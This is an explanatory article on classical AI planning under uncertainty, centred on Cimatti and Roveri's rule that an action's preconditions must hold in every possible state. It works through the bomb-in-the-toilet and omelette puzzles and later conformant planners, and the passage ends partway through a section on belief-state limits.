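# Requiring guaranteed action preconditions in planning under uncertainty

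## Preconditions, uncertainty and the rule against reckless plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called a planner, can work out before anyone acts how to reach a goal. The planner takes a description of the world, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a combination of actions that leads from the present situation to the desired one.

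Most actions work only in the right circumstances. For example, a courier cannot hand over a parcel that is still at the depot. A planner with a full description of the world can check the circumstances for each action. Often the description is only partial, and an action may be usable in some of the situations the world might be in and unusable in others. In *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2000), Cimatti and Roveri do not allow a plan to include such an action, and they call plans that do "reckless". Their rule is easy to accept for handling a wire that might be live. It is less obvious for many other actions, because the case for it depends on what happens if someone tries the action in the wrong circumstances.

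### A chair, a table and two cans of paint

Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh teach the vocabulary with an example problem. A room contains a chair, a table and two cans of paint, and the task is to make the chair and the table the same colour.

A *state* is a complete description of the room: the colour of each piece of furniture, the colour of the paint in each can, and whether each lid is on. An *action* turns one state into another. Its *precondition* must hold in a state for the action to be applicable there, and its *effect* is what the action changes. The precondition of painting the chair from the first can is that the can is open, and the effect is that the chair takes on the colour of the paint. The *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that the two colours match. Russell and Norvig (2010) define preconditions and effects in the same way in *Classical Planning*,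 a chapter of their textbook.

Suppose the list of actions also includes shaking a can. Shaking mixes the paint, and if the lid is off it also splatters the walls. It is possible to shake an open can, so a closed lid is not a precondition in this description. The splatter is a *conditional effect*, meaning that it occurs only if some condition holds, while the action can go ahead either way. A more careful modeller might have made the closed lid a precondition of shaking. A planner may treat the two models very differently, even though they describe the same can.

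In the Edinburgh problem, the planner does not know any of the colours at the start. Its *belief state* is the set of all states the world might be in, given what the planner knows. If both lids are on and each colour is either red or white, the belief state contains 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states, because there are two pieces of furniture and two cans.

The planner can still reach the goal by opening the first can, painting the chair from it, and then painting the table from it. Opening the can leaves 16 possible states. Painting the chair ties its colour to that of the first can, which leaves 8. Painting the table leaves 4, and in all 4 the chair and the table match, though the planner never finds out their colour. This is a *conformant plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal without any observation, from every possible initial state and under every possible outcome. Cimatti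 and Roveri trace the idea to a 1974 problem about a blind robot somewhere in a room. They also mention a similar practical problem, a microprocessor at power-up, whose internal state nobody can observe.

Looking at the furniture is a *sensing action*, an action that reveals whether some fact holds. With it the planner can build a *contingent plan*, which branches on observations made during execution. Here the plan is to look at the chair and the table, stop if they match, and otherwise open a can and paint both. This saves the paint when the furniture already matches. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* notes that some other problems can be solved only with sensing.

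A belief state of this kind is a set of states that does not record how likely each one is. According to *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019), this is the main difference between contingent planning and the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which an agent maximises expected reward while knowing only a probability distribution over states. In a POMDP, "belief state" means that distribution.

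### The all-states rule

Now suppose the planner also lacks the information whether the first can is open. The belief state then contains some states in which painting is applicable and some in which it is not. Cimatti and Roveri settle such cases with a definition. Write Bs for a belief state and α for an action:

α is applicable in Bs if and only if Bs is not empty and α is applicable in every state s in Bs.

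This is the all-states rule. It requires Bs to be non-empty because any statement about "every state" in an empty set is trivially true. In the paint problem, the rule excludes painting as a first step but allows removing the lid, which in the Edinburgh model requires only that the object be a can. After that step the can is open in every remaining state, so painting becomes applicable and the rule has restricted the planner very little.

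Cimatti and Roveri call a plan reckless if it may "take the chance of applying an action without the guarantee of its applicability". They ban such plans because trying an action at the wrong moment can be fatal, as when someone starts to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off. Here the belief state contains two states, power on and power off, and repairing is applicable only in the second, so the rule forbids it for now. If there is a main switch that cuts the power whatever its present state, the planner can put that action first and the repair second. If there is a voltage tester, the planner can test and then branch on the result. If there is neither, it has no acceptable plan, even if the power is almost certainly off.

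The rule permits actions with unpredictable outcomes and ignorance about anything the preconditions do not mention, such as the colour of the paint. Its protection depends on the accuracy of the belief state. *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge During Planning and During Execution* (Bacchus and Petrick, 1998) states the assumption that the agent's knowledge may be incomplete but must be correct, so that the real world is always among the possibilities. If someone has wrongly told the planner that the power is off, the wire is not live in any of the possibilities it considers, and the plan to start the repair at once satisfies the rule.

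### What happens when a precondition fails

Cimatti and Roveri describe their ban on reckless plans as a choice, and course slides titled *Search with Nondeterminate Actions* set out the alternatives for a belief state with two members, s₁ and s₂, that allow different actions. If illegal actions have no effect, the planner may safely consider every action that is legal in s₁ or in s₂, the union of the two sets. If illegal actions might have an effect, it should consider only the actions legal in both, the intersection, as the all-states rule requires.

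So it matters what the modeller meant by a precondition, and there are at least three possibilities. The action may be physically impossible without it, as when the crate to be loaded is in another city. The result may be undefined, meaning that the model doesn't specify what would follow. Or the attempt may be possible but dangerous. The precondition on the electrical repair is of this third kind, as are many in robotics. *Modeling action feasibility in POMDPs with boolean-valued preconditions* (Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues, 2011) treats guaranteed preconditions as mandatory to protect a robot from physical damage.

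One word came to cover all three because of how the notation originated. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971, gave its name to a language for describing actions that most later planning languages build on. The planner assumed a fully known initial state, in which any fact not listed was false. Every precondition was therefore known to be true or known to be false at each step, and the planner never needed to propose an action whose precondition failed. Bacchus and Petrick make the related point that with complete knowledge there is no need to separate what the agent knows from what is true. When its knowledge is incomplete, the agent has to decide whether to act based on what it knows, because it has no direct access to the facts.

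Descriptions of the formalism still disagree about what happens when an action is executed while its precondition is false. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, write that in STRIPS executing such an action is "an error or meaningless". Their own planner avoids the issue by allowing every action to be tried in any state. In the textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), the resulting state is undefined. Other presentations let the action go ahead and change nothing. A planner that knows the state produces the same plans under all of these definitions, which is why the question could stay unsettled for decades.

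Under uncertainty, different assumptions about what happens when an action's preconditions fail can lead to different results. Two matter most for the cases that follow. On the *no-effect reading*, trying the action changes nothing and the plan can continue. On the *fatal reading*, trying it leads to a permanent state outside the goal, such as the electrician being dead or the robot being in pieces.

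The no-effect reading is defensible and sometimes accurate. Younes adopted it in an early proposal for describing actions with random outcomes, which allows a disabled action to be executed. The robotics exercise *Belief State Planner* also uses it. A robot may be anywhere in a maze, and if it receives a command to move into a wall, it stays where it is. In a simple corridor of four squares running north, with a wall at the end, three commands to go north bring the robot to the northernmost square from any starting point. The plan works because moving into the wall has no effect. The all-states rule forbids the first command, because the robot might already be at the wall. If the wall were replaced with an open stairwell, the same three commands would send the robot down the stairs from every starting square except the southernmost.

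Where the model leaves the result undefined, a planner that has to guarantee success must avoid the attempt, much as with the stairwell, because it cannot derive a guarantee. The all-states rule is therefore a sensible default when the planner has no information about why the modeller wrote the precondition. If the modeller only meant that the attempt would be useless, the rule may reject good plans.

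### Carrying out a plan and reaching the goal

A conformant plan guarantees that every step can be carried out and that the plan ends in the goal. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) requires both guarantees to hold from every possible initial state. A plan can meet the first and still fail the second. Suppose the goal is to make a chair and a table the same colour, using two cans of paint whose colours are unknown. A plan to open both cans and paint the chair from one and the table from the other can always be carried out, but the colours may well differ.

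The opposite confusion is subtler, and the formal definition shows why. Cimatti and Roveri compute the result of an action in a belief state, its *image*, by collecting every state that the action might produce from any member:

Image[α](Bs) = { s′ : for some s in Bs, α can lead from s to s′ }

A plan π is a conformant plan for the initial states I and the goal states G if π is applicable in I and Image[π](I) ⊆ G, meaning that every possible end state is a goal state.

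Without (i), condition (ii) would accept the electrical repair even though the wire might be live. If the power is off, the repair leads to a mended device. If the power is on, the repair is not applicable, so the model contains no transition for it, and that state contributes nothing to the image. The only end state is therefore a mended device, which satisfies the goal. Cimatti and Roveri avoid this by defining the image only for actions that are applicable in every state of the belief state.

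Another way to represent the danger is to include it in an action's effects. Bacchus and Petrick discuss a medical example, due to Smith and Weld, in which the goal is to cure a patient's infection without killing the patient. Medication cures a hydrated patient but kills a dehydrated one. Drinking hydrates the patient, and a stain test turns blue if there is an infection. None of the three actions has a precondition, so a doctor can always give the medication, and death is a conditional effect of doing so.

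If it is unknown whether the patient is hydrated, the planner still rejects a plan of medication alone, because the patient could die and the goal excludes death. It accepts a plan of drinking and then medicating, or a contingent plan that begins with the stain test and treats only an infected patient. Every action in this example is always applicable, so the all-states rule excludes nothing, and only the requirement to reach the goal protects the patient. That protection works because someone has described the harm and stated a goal that rules it out. A precondition lets the modeller forbid an action without describing what would go wrong.

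### Fewer actions to consider

Besides preventing dangerous actions, preconditions can reduce the number of actions a planner must consider. Blumenthal and Shani (2023), in *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning*, restate the all-states rule and recommend preconditions for "drastically limiting" this number. Their planner simulates possible futures in a search tree and adds an action to the tree only if its preconditions hold throughout the current belief state. They observe that POMDP models that simply list their states usually have no preconditions, so every action is always available.

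An air cargo problem in Russell and Norvig's chapter illustrates how much preconditions can reduce the number of possible actions. There are ten airports, each with five planes and twenty pieces of cargo. Counting every combination of plane, cargo and airport gives 4,500 flights, 100,000 loadings and 100,000 unloadings, or 204,500 actions. But a plane can leave only from the airport where it is, and it can load only cargo at that airport. With these preconditions, between 450 and 10,450 actions remain in any one state.

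Under uncertainty, the all-states rule excludes more actions, sometimes too many, because an action's preconditions must hold in every state in the belief state. In this model, each flight specifies its departure airport. If a plane might be at either of two airports, every flight it could make fails its precondition in at least one possible state, so the rule excludes them all. The plane can't fly until an observation establishes where it is.

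## The bomb in the toilet, and how the choice of preconditions decides whether a plan exists

A standard test for conformant planners is a puzzle in which one of two packages contains an armed bomb. Nobody can tell which, but dunking the right package in a toilet defuses the bomb. The solution is to dunk both. Cimatti and Roveri call this Moore's puzzle, citing a 1987 article by McDermott, and use a version in which the toilet can clog.

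In this version, dunking a package is possible only if the toilet is clear. Dunking either package may clog the toilet, and flushing always clears it. At the start, the bomb is armed, and the planner does not know which of the two packages contains it or whether the toilet is clogged. The goal is to defuse the bomb and leave the toilet clear.

### Five steps to a defused bomb

Each state specifies which package holds the bomb, whether the bomb is defused, and whether the toilet is clogged. Cimatti and Roveri number the eight possible states as follows.

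| | Armed, toilet clear | Armed, toilet clogged | Defused, toilet clear | Defused, toilet clogged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in package 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Bomb in package 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The initial belief state is {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the goal states are 5 and 7. The plan is Flush; Dunk 1; Flush; Dunk 2; Flush.

| Step | Belief state afterwards | Does the all-states rule allow a dunk next? |
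|---|---|---|
| Start | {1, 2, 3, 4} | No: the toilet is clogged in 2 and 4 |
| Flush | {1, 3} | Yes |
| Dunk 1 | {3, 4, 5, 6} | No: the toilet is clogged in 4 and 6 |
| Flush | {3, 5} | Yes |
| Dunk 2 | {5, 6, 7, 8} | No: the toilet is clogged in 6 and 8 |
| Flush | {5, 7} | Yes, but the plan has reached the goal |

If the bomb is in package 1 (state 1), Dunk 1 defuses it and leaves the toilet either clear or clogged, which gives states 5 and 6. If the bomb is in package 2 (state 3), Dunk 1 leaves it armed and the toilet again either clear or clogged, which gives states 3 and 4. The belief state therefore grows from two states to four. The next flush shrinks it back to two, because states 3 and 4 both lead to 3, and states 5 and 6 both lead to 5.

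The plan never reveals where the bomb was. It can still include Dunk 1, because "the bomb is in package 1" is the condition of a conditional effect, not a precondition of the action. Dunking package 1 is possible whether or not the bomb is in it, and defuses the bomb if it is. The only precondition is that the toilet is clear, and a flush makes that true in every possible state.

In this model, the rule excludes no plan that is guaranteed to disarm the bomb. A planner that ignored it might try to save a step with Flush; Dunk 1; Dunk 2; Flush. The rule forbids this plan, which could fail anyway. If the bomb is in package 2 and the first dunk clogs the toilet, the second package does not go in and the bomb stays armed.

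### Searching backwards from the goal

Cimatti and Roveri's program, the Conformant Model Based Planner (CMBP), finds the plan by working backwards. Its basic operation is the *strong pre-image*. For an action α and a belief state Bs, this is the set of states from which α is certain to lead into Bs:

SPreImage[α](Bs) = { s : α is applicable in s, and Image[α]({s}) ⊆ Bs }

The search adds a state s to the set only if α is applicable in s. The action is therefore applicable in every state in the set, as the all-states rule requires.

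CMBP pairs each belief state it finds with the plan that works from there. It starts with the goal states {5, 7} and the empty plan, and each round adds one action to the front of a plan:

1. Flush gives {5, 6, 7, 8}, since flushing reaches the goal whenever the bomb is already defused. Dunking gives the empty set, because any dunk might leave the toilet clogged.
2. Putting Dunk 1 before that flush gives {1, 5, 7}. Putting Dunk 2 there gives {3, 5, 7}.
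3. Another flush in front extends {1, 5, 7} to {1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8}, which is every state except the two with an armed bomb in package 2.
4. Putting Dunk 2 in front of that plan gives {1, 3, 5, 7}, all the states with a clear toilet.
5. A final flush in front gives all eight states.

The last set contains the four initial states, so its plan (Flush; Dunk 2; Flush; Dunk 1; Flush) is a solution. The branch through {3, 5, 7} produces the same plan with the packages swapped. CMBP examines all plans of one length before any longer ones, so no solution has fewer than five steps.

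The same search can prove that a problem has no conformant plan. Each strong pre-image contains every state from which the action is certain to lead into the required belief state. So, by induction, a plan is conformant for a set of initial states exactly when the belief state paired with that plan contains all of them. CMBP drops a plan only if it has already paired the same belief state with a shorter one. This never rules out a solvable problem, because any action that could go in front of the longer plan could also go in front of the shorter one. Eight states have only 2⁸ = 256 subsets, so the search eventually stops finding new ones. If none of the sets found by then contains all the initial states, no conformant plan exists.

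Some planners of the time had no such stopping point, including CGP, which Smith and Weld presented in *Conformant Graphplan* (1998), and Jussi Rintanen's QBFPLAN. QBFPLAN uses a logic solver to check whether a plan of a given length exists, then tries the next length. On a version with ten packages, it took 17 seconds to find a plan when given a length of 19 steps. Cimatti and Roveri also ran it with a length of 18 steps, and after ten hours of computing time it had not established that there was no such plan.

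### The same puzzle without a plan

Now suppose a modeller thinks of Dunk 1 as "defuse the bomb by dunking package 1". This succeeds only if the bomb is in package 1, so the modeller makes that a precondition, along with the toilet being clear, and does the same for package 2. Each dunk then defuses the bomb, with no condition on the effect.

This is a small change. Three actions and eight states give 24 state-action pairs, and in the original model the action is applicable in 16 of them. The recoding removes four of those 16: Dunk 1 in states 3 and 7, and Dunk 2 in states 1 and 5. A planner that knew where the bomb was would never need these four, because each dunks a harmless package.

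The change leaves no plan for a planner that doesn't know which state it is in. The toilet may be clogged at the start, so the all-states rule permits only a flush, which leads to the belief state {1, 3}. Of these two states, Dunk 1 is applicable only in state 1 and Dunk 2 only in state 3, so the rule permits neither. Another flush leads back to {1, 3}, so the planner can never dunk a package and the bomb stays armed.

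The backward search reaches the same result. As before, it begins with {5, 7} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. Adding Dunk 1 at the front now gives only {1, 5}, and adding a flush before that gives {1, 2, 5, 6}, which is every state with the bomb in package 1. The corresponding sets for package 2 are {3, 7} and {3, 4, 7, 8}. At the next level the search finds nothing new and returns failure, having found a separate plan for each location of the bomb but none that works for both.

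But the original five steps still work under the no-effect reading, where trying an action whose preconditions fail changes nothing. After the first flush, the belief state is {1, 3}. Trying Dunk 1 defuses the bomb if it is in package 1 and otherwise leaves state 3 unchanged, so the belief state becomes {3, 5, 6}. A flush reduces it to {3, 5}. Trying Dunk 2 gives {5, 7, 8}, and the last flush gives {5, 7}, the goal.

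In this model, even the four-step plan that failed in the original (Flush; Dunk 1; Dunk 2; Flush) works. On the no-effect reading, trying to dunk the harmless package does nothing, so it cannot clog the toilet. A real package would go in and might clog it. Because the no-effect reading makes this slightly wrong assumption about the world, it makes the five-step plan work but also accepts a plan that could leave the bomb armed.

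The recoding can fairly be criticised as a modelling mistake, since anyone can dunk a harmless package, and the original model avoids it. But the mistake is easy to make, and some planning languages make it more likely. Graphplan, the planner that Smith and Weld extended, originally accepted only actions without conditional effects. Modellers often split other actions to fit them into such a language. Dunking a package then becomes two actions, one that requires the bomb to be in the package and defuses it, and another that requires the bomb to be elsewhere and doesn't defuse it.

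The split is harmless with complete knowledge, because whenever the toilet is clear, exactly one of the two actions is applicable and the planner knows which. Under uncertainty, a planner that applied the all-states rule to each action separately would find neither applicable in {1, 3}, even though one of them is applicable in each state.

Smith and Weld's planner does split actions in this way, but it records that the parts, which they call aspects, belong to one action. It builds a separate planning graph for each possible world. If it chooses to dunk package 1 in the world where the bomb is inside, it must also account for the effects of dunking package 1 in the world where the bomb is elsewhere, because a planner without sensing cannot confine an action to one possible world. The action as a whole therefore remains available.

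### Which plans the rule excludes

The two versions of the puzzle illustrate a general result that follows from the definitions. We can complete any model with preconditions by specifying what happens when someone tries an action in a state where it is not applicable. The *fatal completion* adds an extra non-goal state, ⊥. Trying an inapplicable action leads to ⊥, and every action tried in ⊥ leads back to ⊥. In the *no-effect completion*, trying an inapplicable action leaves the state unchanged.

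In a completed model, the agent can try every action in every state, so preconditions no longer restrict anything. A plan works if every state it might end in is a goal state.

The plans that work in the fatal completion are exactly the conformant plans under the all-states rule. If a plan satisfies the rule and guarantees the goal in the original model, each of its actions is applicable in every state in which the planner might try it. The added transitions are therefore never used, and the plan ends in the same goal states as before.

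Conversely, a plan that works in the fatal completion must satisfy the rule. If it broke the rule at some step, some possible state at that step would not allow the action, and ⊥ would be among the possible results. Nothing leads out of ⊥, so it would also be among the possible end states, and the plan would not guarantee the goal. Since the plan satisfies the rule, it never uses an added transition, so it also guarantees the goal in the original model.

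If failed preconditions are fatal, then, the rule excludes no plan that the goal guarantee would not already exclude.

For the no-effect completion, only half of the argument holds. A plan that satisfies the rule and guarantees the goal still works, because it never uses an added transition. But a plan that breaks the rule can also work, because an attempt that changes nothing does not stop later steps from succeeding. The rule can therefore exclude every plan that works, as it does in the recoded bomb problem.

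The argument for the first half holds whatever transitions are added. A conformant plan under the rule works in every completion, whether a failed precondition is harmless, fatal or something in between. Conversely, a plan that works in every completion works in the one where failed preconditions are fatal, so it satisfies the rule. The rule therefore amounts to treating every failed precondition as fatal.

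The proof depends on failure being permanent. If a plumber could repair a toilet jammed by a failed attempt, a plan might call the plumber after the failure and still reach the goal. The rule would exclude that plan too, so the equivalence would no longer hold.

Scala and Grastien (2021), in *Non-Deterministic Conformant Planning Using a Counterexample-Guided Incremental Compilation to Classical Planning*, explicitly use the fatal reading. Their planner uses an automaton to record how earlier candidate plans failed. In this automaton, trying an action without its precondition leads to a failure state that no action can leave. They also treat the goal as a final action whose precondition is that the goal holds. A plan that ends in the wrong state therefore fails in the same way as a plan that dunks a package into a clogged toilet, so one test checks both that every action's precondition holds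 and that the plan reaches the goal.

Their main example combines harmless and forbidden moves. A robot starts somewhere in the middle nine cells of a five-by-five grid and must reach the centre, but it cannot observe its position. When it moves right, it may also drift up one cell. Moving against the edge of the grid leaves it where it is, which the model expresses through conditional effects. The top row and the two bottom corners are dangerous, so the model forbids them through a precondition. After each move, the robot must perform a check that is applicable only outside these cells.

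A solution begins with three moves down, which bring the robot to the bottom row from any starting cell because extra moves against the edge do nothing. One move up takes it clear of the corners, and three moves left bring it to the left edge. Its position is then certain, and the rest of the plan takes it to the centre while correcting for the drift. The all-states rule protects the robot from the dangerous cells but still lets it use the edges to find its position.

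This suggests a remedy for the recoded bomb problem, and for any other model in which a failed precondition is harmless. The modeller can turn the precondition into a condition on each of the action's effects. The action's effects then occur in the same states as before, but the action is always applicable, so the rule never excludes it. The dunks need no precondition about the bomb's location, because a condition on the effect already describes how the location matters.

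### The cost of clogging and the cost of the rule

Cimatti and Roveri's experiments from 2000 make it possible to separate the effect of a precondition from the effect of the rule. They tested CMBP against several planners, including CGP and GPT (Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner's planner, unrelated to the later language models). In the one-toilet tests, the toilet starts clear and may end up clogged, so two packages take three steps instead of the five in the worked example.

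Without clogging, a plan for ten packages takes ten steps. When every dunk clogs the toilet, the plan takes 19 steps because it needs nine flushes between the ten dunks. With sixteen packages and certain clogging, the plan takes 31 steps, and CMBP found one in about 99 seconds, compared with 351 for GPT. When clogging was possible but not certain, the plan still took 31 steps, and CMBP took 98 seconds to find one, compared with 486 for GPT.

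The added uncertainty had little effect on CMBP because it represents sets of states by logical formulas instead of listing their members, and a larger set does not necessarily need a longer formula. In the worked example, the formula "not defused" describes all four initial states.

CGP, by contrast, slowed down when actions had to follow one another. It can plan several actions for the same moment, so without clogging it took only 0.02 seconds to find a plan that dunks all ten packages at once. With clogging, the packages had to be dunked one at a time, and CGP took 158 seconds to find a plan for ten packages, while CMBP took 0.7 seconds.

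The nine additional steps for ten packages are flushes, which are needed because each successful dunk clogs the toilet. They would still be needed if dunking into a clogged toilet were allowed but had no effect. The bomb could be in any package, so all ten need a successful dunk, with a flush between any two. The minimum is therefore 19 steps under either rule, or 2p − 1 for p packages, and a planner that risked dunking without knowing the toilet was clear would not find a shorter plan.

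Tests with several toilets, all clear at the start, support the same conclusion. A plan for ten packages takes 18 steps with two toilets and 14 with six, because each additional toilet saves one flush.

A precondition can also eliminate every plan even when the planner is allowed to try impossible actions. In one of Smith and Weld's examples, every dunk clogs the toilet and there is no way to flush it. After one package is dunked, the other cannot go in, so no sequence of actions is certain to defuse the bomb.

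For two packages, the shortest guaranteed plans compare as follows.

| Model | Steps on the no-effect reading | Steps under the all-states rule |
|---|---|---|
| No clogging | 2 | 2 |
| Every dunk clogs, toilet starts clear | 3 | 3 |
| Every dunk clogs, toilet starts clear, no flushing | No plan | No plan |
| Cimatti and Roveri's worked example | 5 | 5 |
| Worked example with the bomb's location as a precondition | 4 | No plan |

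The rule makes a difference only in the last row. In the other models, the only possible precondition is a clear toilet, and a planner that can flush can make this true in every possible state. In the recoded problem, the planner can't guarantee that the bomb is in package 1, because no action moves it there or reveals where it is. If the planner could look inside a package, the rule would allow a plan for this problem too: flush, look, dunk the package with the bomb, and flush again.

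### Conformant planners since 2000

CMBP had to store 131,070 belief states for 16 packages with clogging, and the number roughly doubles with each additional package. Later planners try to avoid this growth, often by considering only a few of the possible initial states at a time.

One such planner is CPCES (Grastien and Scala, 2020). It finds a plan for a small sample of the possible initial states and then searches for a counterexample, an initial state from which the plan fails. It adds the counterexample to the sample and plans again, until it finds a valid plan or proves that none exists. *Improvements to CPCES* (Zhang and Grastien, 2023) made the planner faster, partly by starting with several carefully chosen counterexamples.

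CPCES handles uncertainty only about the initial state. Scala and Grastien's 2021 planner uses a similar loop for actions with uncertain outcomes, such as a dunk that may clog the toilet. On the recoded bomb problem, this planner might first propose a plan that works if the bomb is in package 1. The counterexample would be the case where the bomb is in package 2 and Dunk 1 is inapplicable. Further candidates would fail in similar ways until none were left, and the planner would report that the problem has no solution.

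The iGC planner, presented in *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning* (Fang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), keeps a failed plan and repairs it. It begins with a plan for a single initial state. When it finds another initial state from which the plan fails, it inserts actions so that the plan also works from that state, and removes any sequence of actions that turns out to be redundant. In a coin-collecting problem with about 10¹⁶ possible initial states, iGC considered only 84 of them and produced a 1,009-step plan in 24 seconds.

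Fang and colleagues tested iGC on 1,179 problems. It solved 989, while the best of the eight other planners solved 784. iGC solved all 19 bomb-and-clogging problems in the set. On a related bomb problem, bomb-200-200, it took 6.4 seconds and spent most of that time reading the problem file. Unlike CMBP, iGC does not guarantee the shortest plan, so the two planners' speeds are not directly comparable.

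Fang and colleagues use the same definition as Cimatti and Roveri, under which a plan must be executable from every possible initial state, so the recoded bomb problem has no solution for iGC either. Modellers still have to choose where to put each condition. In Fang and colleagues' introductory example, a robot that may be anywhere on a grid can attempt any move, even into a wall, because no move has a precondition.

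Recent work also applies the idea beyond sequences of abstract actions. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) deals with timed plans that must stay executable and safe, and reach the goal, however the underlying machine behaves. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) describes how to plan robot movements that use contact with the surroundings to reduce uncertainty about the robot's state. Like a flush, such contact reduces the number of possible states so that the plan can safely continue.

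The closest modern counterpart to the bomb problem involves a household robot, described in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026). A model estimates from camera images how likely various facts are. The system then selects states, from most to least likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold set by the user. It applies the all-states rule to this shortened list, looking for a plan that works from every state on it and treating an action as safe only if its preconditions hold in all of them.

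The household description uses both preconditions and conditional effects. Going to an object has the precondition that the object is not in a closed container. In one task, a bowl might be inside a closed cabinet, so the robot plans to open the cabinet first. Holding an object is instead the condition of an effect. An instruction to place a book on a shelf within reach puts the book there if the robot is holding it, and otherwise does nothing. A robot that cannot tell from the image whether it is holding the book may therefore still try the action, which the rule would forbid if holding the book were a precondition.

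In simulation, Azran and colleagues' system completed 87% of the simple tasks and 67% of the hard ones. A system that planned from only the single most likely state completed 40% of the simple tasks and none of the hard ones. These results show the value of planning for several possibilities at once, but they do not isolate the rule's contribution, because the two systems also differ in how they update their beliefs and when they replan.

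Proving that no plan exists remains difficult in practice. A solvable conformant problem has a solution of at most 2^(2ⁿ) steps, where n is the number of facts that describe a state. For the three facts of the bomb problem, this bound is 256, the number of subsets of the eight states. With ten facts, the bound has 309 digits. iGC is guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists only if its underlying planner can list every plan up to this length. The planner that Fang and colleagues used cannot, so a plan may still exist when iGC gives up.

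Azran and colleagues had to leave several kinds of household task out of their evaluation because the conformant planner did not reliably return either a plan or a failure. When the planner reports that it found no plan, their system lets the user lower the probability threshold so that a plan has fewer states to cover.

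## The omelette problem, where no guaranteed plan exists without a test

Cimatti and Roveri wanted to measure how well planners recognise that a problem has no plan, so they took a problem about eggs from Levesque's *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* (1996) and removed the part that makes it solvable.

A cook has two bowls and an unlimited supply of eggs, and wants three good eggs and no bad ones in one of the bowls. Any egg may be bad. The cook can break an egg into a bowl, pour one bowl into the other, or throw a bowl's contents away. One bad egg spoils the whole bowl, and throwing the contents away makes the bowl clean again. In the original problem, the cook can also test whether a bowl is spoiled. Without that test, no conformant plan exists.

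### Why no fixed sequence works

Any fixed sequence of actions breaks a limited number of eggs, and they may all be bad. In that case each bowl is always empty or spoiled, so the sequence cannot end with three good eggs. Making the sequence longer doesn't help, and neither does throwing eggs away, because a fixed sequence throws away the same eggs whether they are good or bad.

No precondition fails here, because the cook can break a bad egg as easily as a good one and always knows how many eggs are in each bowl. The all-states rule therefore permits the cook to break three eggs into a bowl. The cook can always carry out this plan, but it does not guarantee the goal because an egg may be bad.

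Suppose the model is changed slightly so that the goal is to serve an omelette, and serving has the precondition that the bowl contains three good eggs and no bad ones. After the cook breaks three eggs into a clean bowl, serving is applicable in only one of the eight possible combinations of good and bad eggs, so the rule forbids it. Throwing the eggs away leaves the bowl certainly clean but empty, so the rule never permits serving and the cook still has no plan, this time because of the precondition.

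The no-effect reading restored a plan that the rule had excluded in the recoded bomb problem, but it does not restore one here. Suppose that trying to serve a spoiled bowl changes nothing, and that in each round the cook breaks three eggs, tries to serve them and throws away whatever is left. If half of all eggs are good, each round has a one in eight chance of success. The chance of an omelette is about 74% after ten rounds and about 99.9% after fifty, but no number of rounds guarantees one. The cook lacks information that the goal requires, whereas the recoded bomb problem had no plan because of how the modeller described it.

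### Proving that no plan exists

CMBP, which searches backwards from the goal, and GPT can both show that a problem has no conformant plan. Cimatti and Roveri timed them on the omelette problem without the test, with different numbers of eggs.

| Good eggs required | Belief states CMBP stored | CMBP time (seconds) | GPT time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 43 | 0.12 | 32.6 |
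| 15 | 63 | 0.21 | 225.5 |
| 30 | 123 | 0.89 | no time reported |

CMBP had little to search because each additional egg added only four belief states, whereas each additional package in the bomb problem roughly doubled the number. GPT stores every belief state separately and uses an estimate of the distance to the goal to direct its search. Such an estimate can lead a planner to a solution quickly, but it doesn't help when no solution exists, because the planner must then search everything.

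CGP and QBFPLAN, which have no stopping point for unsolvable problems, could not have proved this result at all.

### A test and a loop

With the test restored, the cook can use the first bowl for checking eggs and the second for collecting them:

1. Break an egg into the first bowl and test the bowl.
2. If it is spoiled, throw the egg away. Otherwise pour it into the second bowl.
3. If the second bowl contains fewer than three eggs, go back to step 1.
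4. Serve the contents of the second bowl.

Before the test, the first bowl is spoiled in some states of the belief state and clean in others. The test separates these states, and the plan branches on the result. Only good eggs reach the second bowl, so when it contains three, the precondition of serving holds in every possible state and the all-states rule permits serving.

Levesque defines a plan as a program that the robot knows at the outset will lead to the goal. Such a program may branch and repeat, so the cook does not need to know in advance which eggs are good. The cook knows at the outset that this information will be available before serving.

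The plan needs a loop because the supply of eggs is unlimited and any number of them may be bad. A plan without a loop can break only a limited number of eggs, and those might all be bad. If there were only five eggs and the cook knew that at least three were good, the plan would not need a loop, since testing all five would be enough. It would still need the test, because any three eggs the cook chose might include a bad one.

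The looping plan counts as guaranteed under the definition in Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004), even though the cook might go on finding bad eggs forever. Under this definition, a plan solves a problem if the goal can still be reached from every situation that might arise while the plan is running. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability above zero, such a plan eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, though there may be no limit on how long it takes. For example, if half of all eggs are good, the probability of finding fewer than three good ones among the first 20 is about 0.02%, and it falls towards zero as the cook tries more eggs.

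This guarantee assumes that every egg has its own chance of being good. If the whole supply might be rotten, there is a possible initial state from which the cook can never reach the goal, so the same definition rejects the plan.

### Progress that belief states leave out

Many accounts of planning use a stricter definition. Under it, a plan works from a belief state if it stops there and the goal is certain to hold, or if it prescribes an action after which the rest of the plan works from every belief state that could result. Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues proved in *On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty* that this definition accepts only plans whose number of steps has an upper limit.

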